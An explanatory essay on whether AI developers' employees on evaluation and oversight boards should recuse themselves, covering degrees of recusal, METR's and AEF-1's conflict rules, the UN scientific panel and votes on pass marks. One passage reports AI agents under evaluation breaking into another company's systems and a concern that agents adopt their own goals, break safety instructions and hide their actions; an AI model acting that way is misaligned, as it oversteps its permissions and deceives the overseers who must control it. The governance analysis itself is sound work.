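# Recusing AI developers' employees on oversight bodies from decisions about their own organisation's models

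## What does it mean to recuse a developer's employee?

Recusal means withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Judges withdraw from cases that involve their relatives or former clients, and members of boards and expert committees withdraw from matters that involve their employer. Some bodies that test AI models, or set the standards for testing them, have members who work for the companies that build the models. The usual safeguard is to recuse these employees, so that they take no part when their employer's model comes up. Bodies differ in what they count as taking no part, and in how much influence a recused employee keeps.

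Suppose a nonprofit evaluator, which tests AI models and publishes the results, has a board of nine members, one of whom works for developer A. The evaluator's staff have tested A's new model and concluded that it fails a safety threshold, a limit on dangerous behaviour that the evaluator set before the test. The board must decide whether to publish this finding, and A's managers would much prefer that it did not. The employee declares her job and does not vote, so the other eight decide. She may still have influenced their decision by speaking before the vote, helping the chair draw up the agenda, or discussing the result with two colleagues at dinner the week before.

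### The terms

An oversight body is a board, committee or panel that assesses AI models, sets the standards for assessing them, or can approve or delay their release. The evaluator's board is one example, and real ones differ widely in their powers and rules. A developer is a company that builds AI models. An employee member is a member of an oversight body who is currently on a developer's payroll. A professor who left A two years ago is not an employee member, though she may well have a conflict of interest. The other eight people on the board are disinterested members as long as they have no conflict on the matter being considered.

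A conflict of interest is a situation in which a member's other interest or loyalty could sway their judgement on a matter, whether or not it does. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter on conflicts in medicine, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that carries a risk, so a conflict exists even if the person would never give in to it. Telling a developer's employee that she has a conflict is therefore not an accusation, and she can have one even if her record is spotless.

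The OECD (2003), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adds a category of "apparent" conflict in its guidelines for public officials, for cases where an interest only seems able to sway the official. The National Academies chapter rejects this distinction because outsiders can rarely see motives, so every conflict is partly a matter of appearance, and because the label "perceived" invites people to take some conflicts less seriously. The disagreement makes little difference for the employee member, whose job at A is a real interest under both definitions.

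Recusal means withdrawing from a matter because of a conflict of interest, though how far members withdraw varies widely. In 1999 the US Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for federal employees, took a broad view, saying that a recused employee had to avoid "any official involvement" in the matter. Abstention means not voting. A member who abstains may still attend, speak and read the papers, and may do so for reasons unrelated to a conflict, such as having missed the briefing.

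Recusal differs from disclosure, divestment and ineligibility, which policies often list beside it. Disclosure means telling colleagues or the public about the interest, and it changes nothing else. In a register of interests from NICE, the body that writes treatment guidance for England's health service, one committee member's continuing paid work for Abbott Diagnostics is marked "declare and participate". Under the OECD guidelines, declaring a conflict does not by itself resolve it, and the organisation has to consider a further step. Divestment means selling the interest, usually shares. An employee who sells her shares in A has one less reason to favour A, but she keeps her seat and her vote. Ineligibility means that developers' employees may not serve at all.

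OECD training slides distinguish measures that act on the official's private interest, such as declaring and divesting, from those that act on the official's role, such as recusal and reassignment. A recused member keeps the job at A and the seat on the board but takes no part in one matter. The OECD guidelines suggest recusal where a conflict is unlikely to recur often, and treat case-by-case recusal as inappropriate where the conflict is likely to continue. Recusal therefore suits an evaluator that tests one of A's models every five years better than one that tests them every few months.

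### The ladder of recusal

The table shows how far the employee can withdraw. Each row adds one restriction to those above it, and the right-hand column gives an example of what she can still do about the finding on A's model.

| Rung | What the employee gives up | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her vote | Argue at the meeting against publication |
| 2 | Her part in the discussion | Sit at the table and hear who says what |
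| 3 | Her place in the room | Read the test report and the draft finding |
| 4 | The papers | Help to decide when the question comes up, and in what form |
| 5 | Her part in the agenda | Talk to colleagues between meetings |
| 6 | Informal contact on the matter | Nothing on this matter, though she works with the same eight people on everything else |

Full recusal covers all six rungs. The fifth is agenda-setting, or deciding which questions the board faces, when, in what order and with which options. For example, "Shall we publish?" could instead be put to the board as "Shall we publish now, or give A ninety days to respond?" A hesitant board may find it much easier to choose the delay than to refuse publication outright.

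Some published rules specify degrees of recusal. The UK National Screening Committee has a category of "partial exclusion", in which a person may join the discussion or give advice but takes no part in developing or deciding on the recommendation. The committee may also limit the person to answering direct questions. Under guidance on NICE's *Declaration of interests policy* (2019), members who have publicly expressed views on a topic may have to leave the meeting, may stay to answer questions without taking part in the decision, or may only have to declare their views openly. The OECD guidelines list not voting, withdrawing from discussion and not receiving documents as alternatives.

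Two boards can both truthfully report that a member "recused herself" even if one let her argue until the vote and the other never showed her the test report. A board may also keep an employee out of the discussion but still give her the report, for example by emailing it to all nine members on Monday and sending her out of the room on Friday. Her duties under nonprofit law are a separate question from what "recused" can mean.

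### What ties the employee to the employer

Salary is an employee's most obvious tie to a developer. The National Academies chapter suggests comparing an interest with typical income in the profession and considering how long and how close the relationship is. By either measure, a full-time job at A counts for more than an occasional consulting fee.

The employee may also own shares in A. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many experts on frontier AI (the most capable models) hold equity in the companies that build it. A finding that A's model fails a threshold could directly lower the value of the employee's shares.

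Her career also depends on A, because people there decide on her next promotion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists reasons a developer's staff might keep quiet when outside reviewers ask about breaches of safety commitments. They may fear retaliation from managers or peers, want to keep a high income, or follow a company "code of silence". An employee who sits on an evaluator's board could feel the same pressures, particularly if her colleagues at A can find out what she said.

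Loyalty to an organisation can require recusal even when the person has no money at stake. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which contains the ethics rules for US federal staff, gives the example of an education official who sits unpaid on the board of a nonprofit. A grant to the nonprofit would not affect her own finances, but she must still stay out of the review of its application because the rule treats the organisation's financial interests as hers.

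Confidentiality duties, by contrast, restrict what the employee can tell the board. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists nondisclosure agreements among the things that may compromise auditors hired by technology companies, and a developer's own staff have similar obligations. The employee may know that A's internal tests found the same failure but be unable to say so.

The last tie is shared belief. Someone who chose to work at A probably thinks A's approach to safety is reasonable, and may sincerely find the evaluator's threshold too strict. NICE treats publicly expressed views as a non-financial interest, which members must declare.

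Selling her shares would leave an employee's other ties to A in place. The sale may also be incomplete, since employees often hold stock that they receive only if they stay. Resigning from A would end the salary and most of the career tie, but friendships, beliefs and many confidentiality duties would remain. Conflict policies still concentrate on money. The National Academies chapter explains that financial interests are more objective and easier to quantify than others, and does not claim that they corrupt people more. An employee who has sold her shares can therefore appear to have no conflict in a register of financial holdings while she still depends on A for her living.

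### When a recusal is effective

A recusal is effective if the body reaches the decision it would have reached had the member never belonged to it. For the evaluator, this counterfactual test compares what the eight decided while A's employee was their recused colleague with what the same eight would have decided if she had never joined.

"Decision" must include the date and wording as well as the yes or no. Suppose the board would have announced in March that the model "fails" the threshold, but instead announces in June that it "does not yet fully meet" it. If the employee's membership caused the difference, the recusal was not effective, even though all eight other members would have voted to publish either way. Had she never joined, somebody else might have held the ninth seat and tipped a close vote. The simplest comparison leaves that seat empty, so that the test measures the effect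 of her membership and not that of a replacement.

Any influence counts under this test, whether or not it favours A and whether it makes the decision better or worse. Her colleagues might be so anxious to look independent of A that they publish a weak finding they would otherwise have sent back for more testing. The recusal would then have failed, even though A gained nothing from her seat. If she points out a real error in how the staff ran their test, and the board corrects it, the decision is better but the recusal was still not effective. Bodies that keep conflicted experts in the room do so partly to get such corrections. The UK NSC, for example, gives the need for specialist knowledge as a reason for not excluding a person at all.

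Nobody can observe what the board would have decided without the employee. Minutes may record who voted and who left the room, but they are unlikely to record a conversation at dinner. The vote count does not help much either. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court considered a judge who took full part in a case from which he should have withdrawn. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, quotes an earlier passage saying that one participant's influence "can never be measured with precision". It adds that if the judge's vote was not needed for the result, this may mean only that he had persuaded the others. A summary of the ruling in an extract from the Indiana Courts (2016) adds that appellate deliberations are generally confidential, so it is "neither possible nor productive" to ask whether a judge swayed colleagues. A board member who withdraws has less opportunity to persuade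 than that judge had, but her influence is hard to detect for much the same reasons. Asking the people involved may not settle the question, because an interest can influence someone who is not conscious of it, as the National Academies chapter notes.

Public trust is a second, separate test. According to the National Academies, conflict-of-interest policies are meant to protect the integrity of professional judgement and to sustain public confidence in it. To sustain that confidence, an institution has to avoid conditions that would lead reasonable people to suspect improper influence, whether or not there was any. Under the OECD guidelines, managers should consider whether a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts would think the organisation's integrity is at risk. This matters a good deal for an evaluator, because its published findings are of little use to people who do not believe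 them.

A recusal can pass one test and fail the other. The employee may withdraw completely, leaving the eight to decide as they would have without her, and readers may still distrust the evaluator when it clears A's next model. Readers may also fully trust a board with tidy minutes while she decides matters by telephone. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who sit on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an institution demonstrates it has avoided capture by being clear about its structure and how it decides. Such clarity gives outsiders grounds for trust, but it covers only the contacts that a board knows about and records.

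People can also lose trust before anyone has had time to look for influence. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science, took a job at the developer Anthropic and planned to remain chair. Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Five days after starting the job, too soon to learn whether the safeguards worked, he announced that he would step down as chair. He said he wanted to avoid a distraction, while the Guardian reported that he was under pressure from senior members of Parliament. Parliament now wants to see the assessments the department relied on.

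## Where do developers' employees sit on AI oversight bodies, and what rules apply to them?

Developers' employees sit on the boards of some bodies that publish guidance on AI. At least one sits on the United Nations' scientific panel, which in September 2026 assessed an incident at OpenAI. Organisations that test models have written rules on conflicts of interest, but the best-known rules mainly cover the staff who carry out tests rather than board members.

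How much a seat matters depends on what the body decides. Guidance usually applies to all developers, and they can often ignore it, so an employee member has few chances to favour her own employer. A finding about a named model could delay a release or worry investors, so even a small change of wording may be worth a lot to the company.

### Bodies that publish guidance

The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page listed 17 board members in July 2026, and six of them worked for developers: Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Sara Duffer (Amazon), Jerremy Holland (Apple), Helen King (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) and Brittany Smith (OpenAI). The Partnership, a nonprofit that technology companies founded in 2016, publishes guidance on developing and using AI responsibly. Other board members come from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, Brown University and the University of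 Pretoria, among others. The page gives no employer for three members, so more than six may work for developers.

Two of the six have titles beyond an ordinary seat. Smith chairs the development committee, which in a nonprofit usually handles fundraising, and Holland is chair emeritus. A board's chair, vice-chairs and treasurer usually have more say over its agenda. The page does not list any of the four people in those roles as working for a developer, but the chair and one vice-chair are among the three people without a stated employer.

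The Partnership does not approve or block models, and recusal would fit much of its work badly. If its board were considering guidance on how developers should report accidents, all six employee members would have a conflict of interest, and their withdrawal would leave eleven people to decide. If an accident at OpenAI had prompted the guidance and only Smith withdrew, the remaining sixteen would still include five employees of other developers, who might well be thinking about accidents at their own companies. A list of board members identifies who might need to withdraw, but does not record whether they ever did.

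Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, in 2023. It publishes reports based on what its member firms already do. In a technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how firms bring in outsiders "where appropriate" to check claims about safety. Developers' own teams typically carry out both main stages of a risk assessment, first examining what a model can do and then the measures that reduce the danger. Outside assessors can complement either stage.

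All developers have an interest in how much outside checking comes to be seen as normal. Recusing one firm's employee would do little about this, because the remaining members from other firms would have much the same interest. The Forum is at least open about whose practices it describes, so readers can discount its advice accordingly. They would find that harder with a body that presented itself as neutral.

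MLCommons, an industry consortium known mainly for its tests of computing speed, comes closer to judging particular products, because its AILuminate benchmark grades named chatbots on how they respond to hazardous requests. Much of the influence over a grade comes before testing, when people choose the questions and decide how many bad answers a good grade allows. A developer's employee who took part in those choices could affect her employer's grade even if she properly recused herself when the consortium approved it.

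### METR's judgements on named developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Unlike the Partnership on AI, it publishes findings about individual companies.

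Some of these findings are unwelcome to the company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

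METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The timing made this judgement sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

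An employee of Anthropic on METR's board would therefore have had a good deal to gain or lose. Such an appointment would also seem awkward because METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The donation rule does not govern who may sit on the board, but METR would find it hard to explain why it gave a seat to someone whose money it would refuse. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a critical blog post by Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a researcher who studies ties between AI companies and the people who examine them, names one METR board member, Rajiv Dattani. It notes that he is METR's former chief operating officer and was once a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator, and neither of those roles was at a developer.

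A developer can also affect what an evaluator publishes without having anyone on the evaluator's board. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the November review, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers to speed up. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended on it. But readers had to take more on trust than if they had seen the full evidence, which makes it more important to know who wrote the assessment and what ties they had.

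### METR's conflict policy

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can, and to disclose any that remain in the assessment itself. Bak-Coleman quotes the test in METR's full policy for deciding whether a conflict is serious. METR's people are to write down every potential conflict of the staff working on a risk assessment, and what each of them contributed. They then imagine publishing this account and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

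The test covers "any potential conflict(s)", so it could include a job that someone left last year, an offer they are considering, or shares that their spouse owns. It also depends on how much the person contributed. A reader might not mind if an evaluator with a friend at Anthropic had checked the spelling, but might object strongly if that evaluator had drafted the conclusion.

However, METR applies the test to itself, and people are not always good at guessing how their own conduct looks to strangers. The test, like a similar OECD test for public officials, also measures trust, so it would miss any influence that no reader suspected.

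METR promises to mitigate a conflict that fails the test, but it still has to decide how. It could ask a colleague to check the evaluator's work or take the evaluator off the project. The promise to mitigate therefore does not correspond to any single rung on the ladder of recusal. METR also promises to disclose any conflict that remains after mitigation, but disclosure is not a rung on the ladder.

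The test refers to "staff working on the risk assessment", so it would not apply to developer A's employee on the evaluator's board if she did no work on the assessment. She might still have helped to decide whether METR should take the assessment on, how many people to assign to it, or who should lead the organisation. The focus on staff is understandable, since they gather the evidence and write the findings.

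METR does have a system that could keep papers away from a conflicted person, which is the fourth rung. METR (2026), in a post on protecting confidential information, describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", meaning that only some people inside METR have access. The levels apply to unreleased models, relationships with AI companies and funding, among other things. METR designed them mainly to prevent leaks, but they could also prevent a board member from reading about her employer if someone thought to restrict her access.

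### AEF-1 and evaluation staff

AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. The Forum has urged developers, in an open letter, to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), several evaluators have voluntarily adopted the standard, which includes questions about how an evaluation took place and about conflicts of interest.

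One evaluation of an OpenAI model illustrates what the standard can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reported in its AEF-1 disclosure that it had received only four, and that evaluators often need at least 20. This let readers see how rushed the work had been, but SecureBio did not get more time and had to reduce the scope of its assessment.

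The standard handles conflicts in a similar way. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes three of its provisions that could apply to a developer's employee. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and it must say whether any "evaluation staff working on the evaluation" also work for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

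None of these provisions requires a board member to recuse herself. A single employee on a board of nine would not normally give her company control of the evaluator. The question about jobs covers only evaluation staff, so an evaluator with A's employee on its board could test A's model and truthfully answer "No". It might have to mention her under the general duty to disclose, but only if it considered her seat relevant to the evaluation.

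The table compares AEF-1's employment question with METR's test for five people whom an evaluator of A's model might have to consider.

| Person | AEF-1's employment question | METR's reasonable-person test |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator who also works for A | The answer is "Yes" | Covered |
| An evaluator who also works for A's direct competitor | The answer is "Yes" | Covered if it is a potential conflict |
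| An evaluator who left A last year | The answer is "No" | Covered if it is a potential conflict |
| An evaluator discussing a job with A | The answer is "No" | Covered if it is a potential conflict |
| A board member who works for A and has no part in the evaluation | The answer is "No" | Outside the wording |

### Recent jobs and pending offers

Bak-Coleman's main complaint about AEF-1 concerns the third and fourth rows. He argues that every conflict policy he has read covers recent interests, whereas AEF-1's employment question covers only current employment. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about the 48 months before they submitted a paper. An evaluator who resigned from a developer on Friday and began testing its model on Monday would not have to answer "Yes" to AEF-1's question.

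Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. METR credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report evaluated OpenAI, among other companies, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job there. Bak-Coleman also mentions Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in the company's report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce. Bak-Coleman does not show that the earlier work changed a finding in either case, but he argues that readers should have been able to take it into account.

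Bak-Coleman, citing the disclosures in METR's own report, says that one evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and that METR nevertheless recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. If his account is right, the answer was accurate because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic, and disclosing the talks was consistent with METR's promise to disclose the conflicts it has not removed. It would also mean that the AEF-1 question did not cover a conflict that METR itself thought worth mentioning.

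Disclosure seems a fairly weak remedy here, because someone hoping for a job at Anthropic has an obvious reason not to annoy the people there. That incentive may be stronger than the one facing an employee whose job is secure. US law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. METR could have applied the same rule, or kept the evaluator on the project but away from the conclusions. Bak-Coleman's example does not include what the evaluator worked on, so the case cannot be placed on the ladder.

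The assessment gives no sign that METR was lenient with Anthropic. NDTV reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at a time when Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement might mean that METR was right, or that its conclusions were comfortable for Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because much of the evidence is missing from the published version.

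The Forum's side of the argument consists mainly of AEF-1 itself. After Bak-Coleman's first post in November, people involved in the project pointed him to the standard, and he wrote the December post about what he found in it. METR's reasonable-person test is a partial defence for METR because it covers past and future jobs, but it does not help other evaluators that use AEF-1 without a policy of their own.

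Barring former employees of developers for four years would leave evaluators with fewer skilled staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise alongside independence among the things an evaluator needs, and many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so at a developer. Asking them to disclose their past jobs would take almost no effort, though, and Bak-Coleman's criticism seems right on this point. The Forum could largely meet it by adding a few words about recent and prospective work to the question it already asks.

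### Competitors, customers and access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor, but does not expressly forbid the developer's competitors from doing so. His example is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor, meaning that Goodfire's staff would work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

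For comparison, he cites the rules of two American heart associations, which treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. That definition of a conflict is wider than AEF-1's rule on control, but the associations require little of the members it covers. These members may join the discussion and only have to give up their vote on the recommendations the tie affects, which is the least demanding form of recusal.

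Developers have their own conditions for evaluators. Anthropic wants them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. This is closer to ineligibility than to recusal, and Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows how hard it is to apply. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. NPR reports that Accenture also had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. The firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

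METR has no such contract, but it relies on developers for access to their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". This pressure applies to the whole organisation, so recusing one person would not relieve it. Bak-Coleman similarly objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope that the developer will invite it back.

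### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to inform its deliberations. The panel has 40 members from all regions, including Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The panel cannot stop a model's release, but it can judge a particular developer's actions.

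It did so in September 2026, in a brief about AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel's deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

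Barral's employer, Google DeepMind, had an interest in both findings. It competes with OpenAI, so it might benefit if the panel blamed the incident on OpenAI's carelessness. It also trains AI agents, so it would have less reason to welcome a conclusion that the usual training methods are dangerous. A rule that recused members only from matters about their own employer would not have applied to her, because the incident was at another company.

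On the day the panel released the brief, Barral was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She replied publicly that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times reports that Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate who also spoke at the event, made much the same complaint about talk of killer robots. Barral's remark is therefore poor evidence that her employer influenced her, although it does not show that she was free of influence either.

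The public dispute over the panel's independence was about donors. On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, which alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. No UN statement or major news outlet appears to have confirmed the acknowledgement of "conflicts" that the headline attributes to the UN, so that claim warrants caution.

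Bak-Coleman makes a related complaint about evaluators, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up organisations to evaluate those companies. If either complaint is right, recusing developers' employees would not solve the problem, because a member whose research depends on such a donor may never have worked for a developer, and the donor may have invested in several developers at once.

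## Which decisions count as being about one's own organisation's models?

A recusal rule applies only to the decisions that a body treats as conflicted. Suppose the evaluator's board decides that A's employee has a conflict only when A's own model comes up. She leaves the room for that item but still votes on the model of developer B, A's main competitor, on the pass mark that every model must meet, and on the evaluator's budget. She could do a good deal for A through those votes without breaking the rule.

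### A verdict on the employer's model

The conflict of interest is clearest when the board decides whether to publish the finding that A's model failed. The eight members without a conflict make that decision, and how much influence A's employee keeps depends on which level of recusal the board uses.

The board still has to settle what "A's model" includes. A start-up might build a coding agent on top of A's model and sell it under its own name. If the evaluator finds that the agent writes malicious code on request, the fault may well lie in A's model, and customers could conclude this even if the report doesn't mention A. The board also has to settle whether the rule covers retests, corrections and complaints. A narrow rule might keep A's employee out of the original verdict but let her vote three months later on whether to test the model again. The board could avoid most of these arguments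 with a rule that covers any decision about A's models or about products that other companies build on them.

### A verdict on a rival's model

When the board considers B's model, A's employee stays and votes. A bank choosing between the two models might buy A's if the evaluator announces that B's has failed, so A's employee has a reason to be harsh. She may also have a reason to be lenient, because if the board accepts a complaint from B that the test was unrealistic, A can make the same complaint about its own result next month. Her colleagues therefore can't correct for her interest by assuming she will always be against B.

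A test report on B's unreleased model might describe abilities that A's managers would like to know about. Taking away the vote of A's employee would not stop her from reading the report, so the board would also have to withhold it from her.

The rule Bak-Coleman cites from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology also covers decisions that affect competitors. Under their *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), experts on guideline-writing committees may discuss recommendations that affect a company they have ties to, or its competitors, but may not vote on them. Each committee votes confidentially in writing, its chair and an adviser check that the right people abstained, and the published guideline lists the recusals.

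The rule applies only to people with looser ties, such as consultants. The associations bar industry employees from the committees altogether, including part-time employees and company board members. At least 51% of each writing committee, or five people out of nine, must also have no relevant tie. The chair may send out anyone who seems to have undue influence on a discussion, whether or not they have declared a tie. A's employee could not join such a committee, so the rule is a poor precedent for letting her argue about B's model and then abstain. It does support treating B's model as a conflict for her, as does AEF-1's question about direct competitors.

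An evaluating organisation can itself have a tie to a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, which develops tools for analysing what happens inside AI models. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "our investment in Goodfire", but does not give the size of the stake. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that the four assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

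If Anthropic still owns its shares in Goodfire, it could gain from an unfavourable finding about OpenAI. It could also gain if Goodfire's work for OpenAI went well and raised the value of those shares. Goodfire's ties to OpenAI may be the greater concern. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also quotes OpenAI's description of the assignment, which says Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. He thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire will probably have fewer chances to judge OpenAI than the word "assessor" suggests, but it will see a lot of confidential material.

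A shareholder is not normally entitled to see the source code of a company's clients, and nothing in the announcements indicates that Anthropic will. Recusal is of little use here because Anthropic's investment is in Goodfire as a whole, so recusing any one employee would not remove the conflict. OpenAI could ask Goodfire to disclose the stake and to promise in writing not to share what it learns with its investors.

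### A rule for every developer

The pass mark applies equally to all developers, so it looks more neutral than a verdict on one of them. Suppose the evaluator gives each model 100 dangerous requests and counts how many it helps with. A's model helps with six, B's with three and developer C's with nine. The table shows what happens under three possible limits.

| Most requests a model may help with | A's model (6) | B's model (3) | C's model (9) |
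|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 7 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The staff propose a limit of five, and someone moves to raise it to seven. The eight disinterested members split four to four, which would have kept the limit at five, but A's employee votes for seven and the motion passes. When A's result of six comes up, she recuses herself and leaves the room. The other eight correctly record that it is within the limit, but it would have exceeded the limit without her earlier vote.

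The board could set the limit before it tests anything, so that nobody knows whom a given number will help. This is sensible, but it works less well if a member's employer has run similar tests. If A has already put its model through 100 requests, its employee may know roughly where the limit needs to be for the model to pass. Choices about method can also favour one developer. For example, a rule that each model gets only one attempt at a task would help a developer whose model usually needs three attempts to succeed at a dangerous task.

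The same problem arises in US federal ethics law, since officials write rules for industries as well as deciding individual cases. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they knowingly have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation can count as taking part, so abstaining from the vote is not enough. The law also treats some other people's interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, an outside employer or an organisation on whose board the official sits. Under the regulations, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. A small effect can qualify, but not one that depends on a long chain of speculative events.

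The regulations divide decisions into three groups.

| Kind of decision | What it covers | When the official must stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Particular matter involving specific parties | A contract, application, investigation or similar decision about named people or organisations | When it directly and predictably affects one of the interests above. A separate impartiality rule can also apply, for example when a party employed the official within the past year |
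| Particular matter of general applicability | A decision that names nobody but focuses on a distinct class, such as safety standards for trucks on interstate highways | When it directly and predictably affects one of the interests above, though with wider exemptions |
| Broad policy | A decision about a large and diverse group, such as an overall reform of health care | Section 208 does not apply |

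A verdict on A's model would belong in the first row, and so would a verdict on B's. An official who worked for A would have to stay out of the decision on B's model if its effect on A were direct and predictable, which could be hard to judge. The link would be close if only two companies were competing for a contract and B's failure would give it to A, but if the finding made B look only a little worse, the effect on A might be too speculative.

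The pass mark belongs in the second row because only a few companies build the most capable models, and they are easy to identify. An official with an interest in A would therefore normally have to stay out of the decision on the pass mark too, even though the rule doesn't name A.

Federal agencies often appoint outside experts to advisory committees, and many of these experts keep their ordinary jobs. An exemption lets them take part in a general matter that affects their employer, provided that it affects the employer only as a member of the class and in no special way. The exemption covers the interest that comes from the job, but not any shares the expert owns in the employer. An employee of A who owned no shares in it could thus help a federal committee choose a pass mark, if the mark made much the same difference to every developer. She would have trouble relying on the exemption for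 the choice between five and seven, because that choice changes the result only for A.

This law does not bind a private evaluator, but the evaluator's board could borrow the test in the exemption. Before voting on a general rule, the board could ask the staff whether any option would change only one developer's result. The staff would need to answer without telling A's employee the scores. They would also find it difficult to answer if nobody could yet predict the rule's effects, and the board might then reasonably keep her out of the vote as a precaution.

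The AHA/ACC rules are less careful about votes on a finished guideline. Members of the standing committees that oversee the writing committees can vote on it whatever their ties, because they are approving the document as a whole. A member with a tie to a drug company can vote for a guideline that contains a recommendation about that company's drug. The associations presumably rely on the earlier, stricter votes on each recommendation. An evaluator that held only a final vote would not have that safeguard.

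### Budget, hiring and priorities

A decision about money or staff may affect developer A even if nobody mentions models. Suppose the evaluator can afford four full assessments a year, but developers release twelve important models. If the board ranks A's model fifth, the evaluator won't test it. A's employee will then have no verdict to recuse herself from, and the minutes will show no conflict.

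The choice of subject can matter almost as much. A's model might be good at refusing questions about biological weapons but bad at refusing to write malicious software. If the board spends most of its budget on biology, A will look safer than it would under an even split. The board member from A might sincerely think the board should spend more on biology, and she might be right. But her colleagues can't easily tell whether she would think so if she worked for B.

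Hiring decisions affect developers more slowly. The board might choose between two candidates for head of testing, one who wants to publish every failure and one who prefers to give developers time to fix problems. A and every other developer would probably prefer the second. Under the federal test, the effect on A would usually be too indirect to require recusal. But the new head could influence dozens of findings over five years, more than a board member could with one vote on one model.

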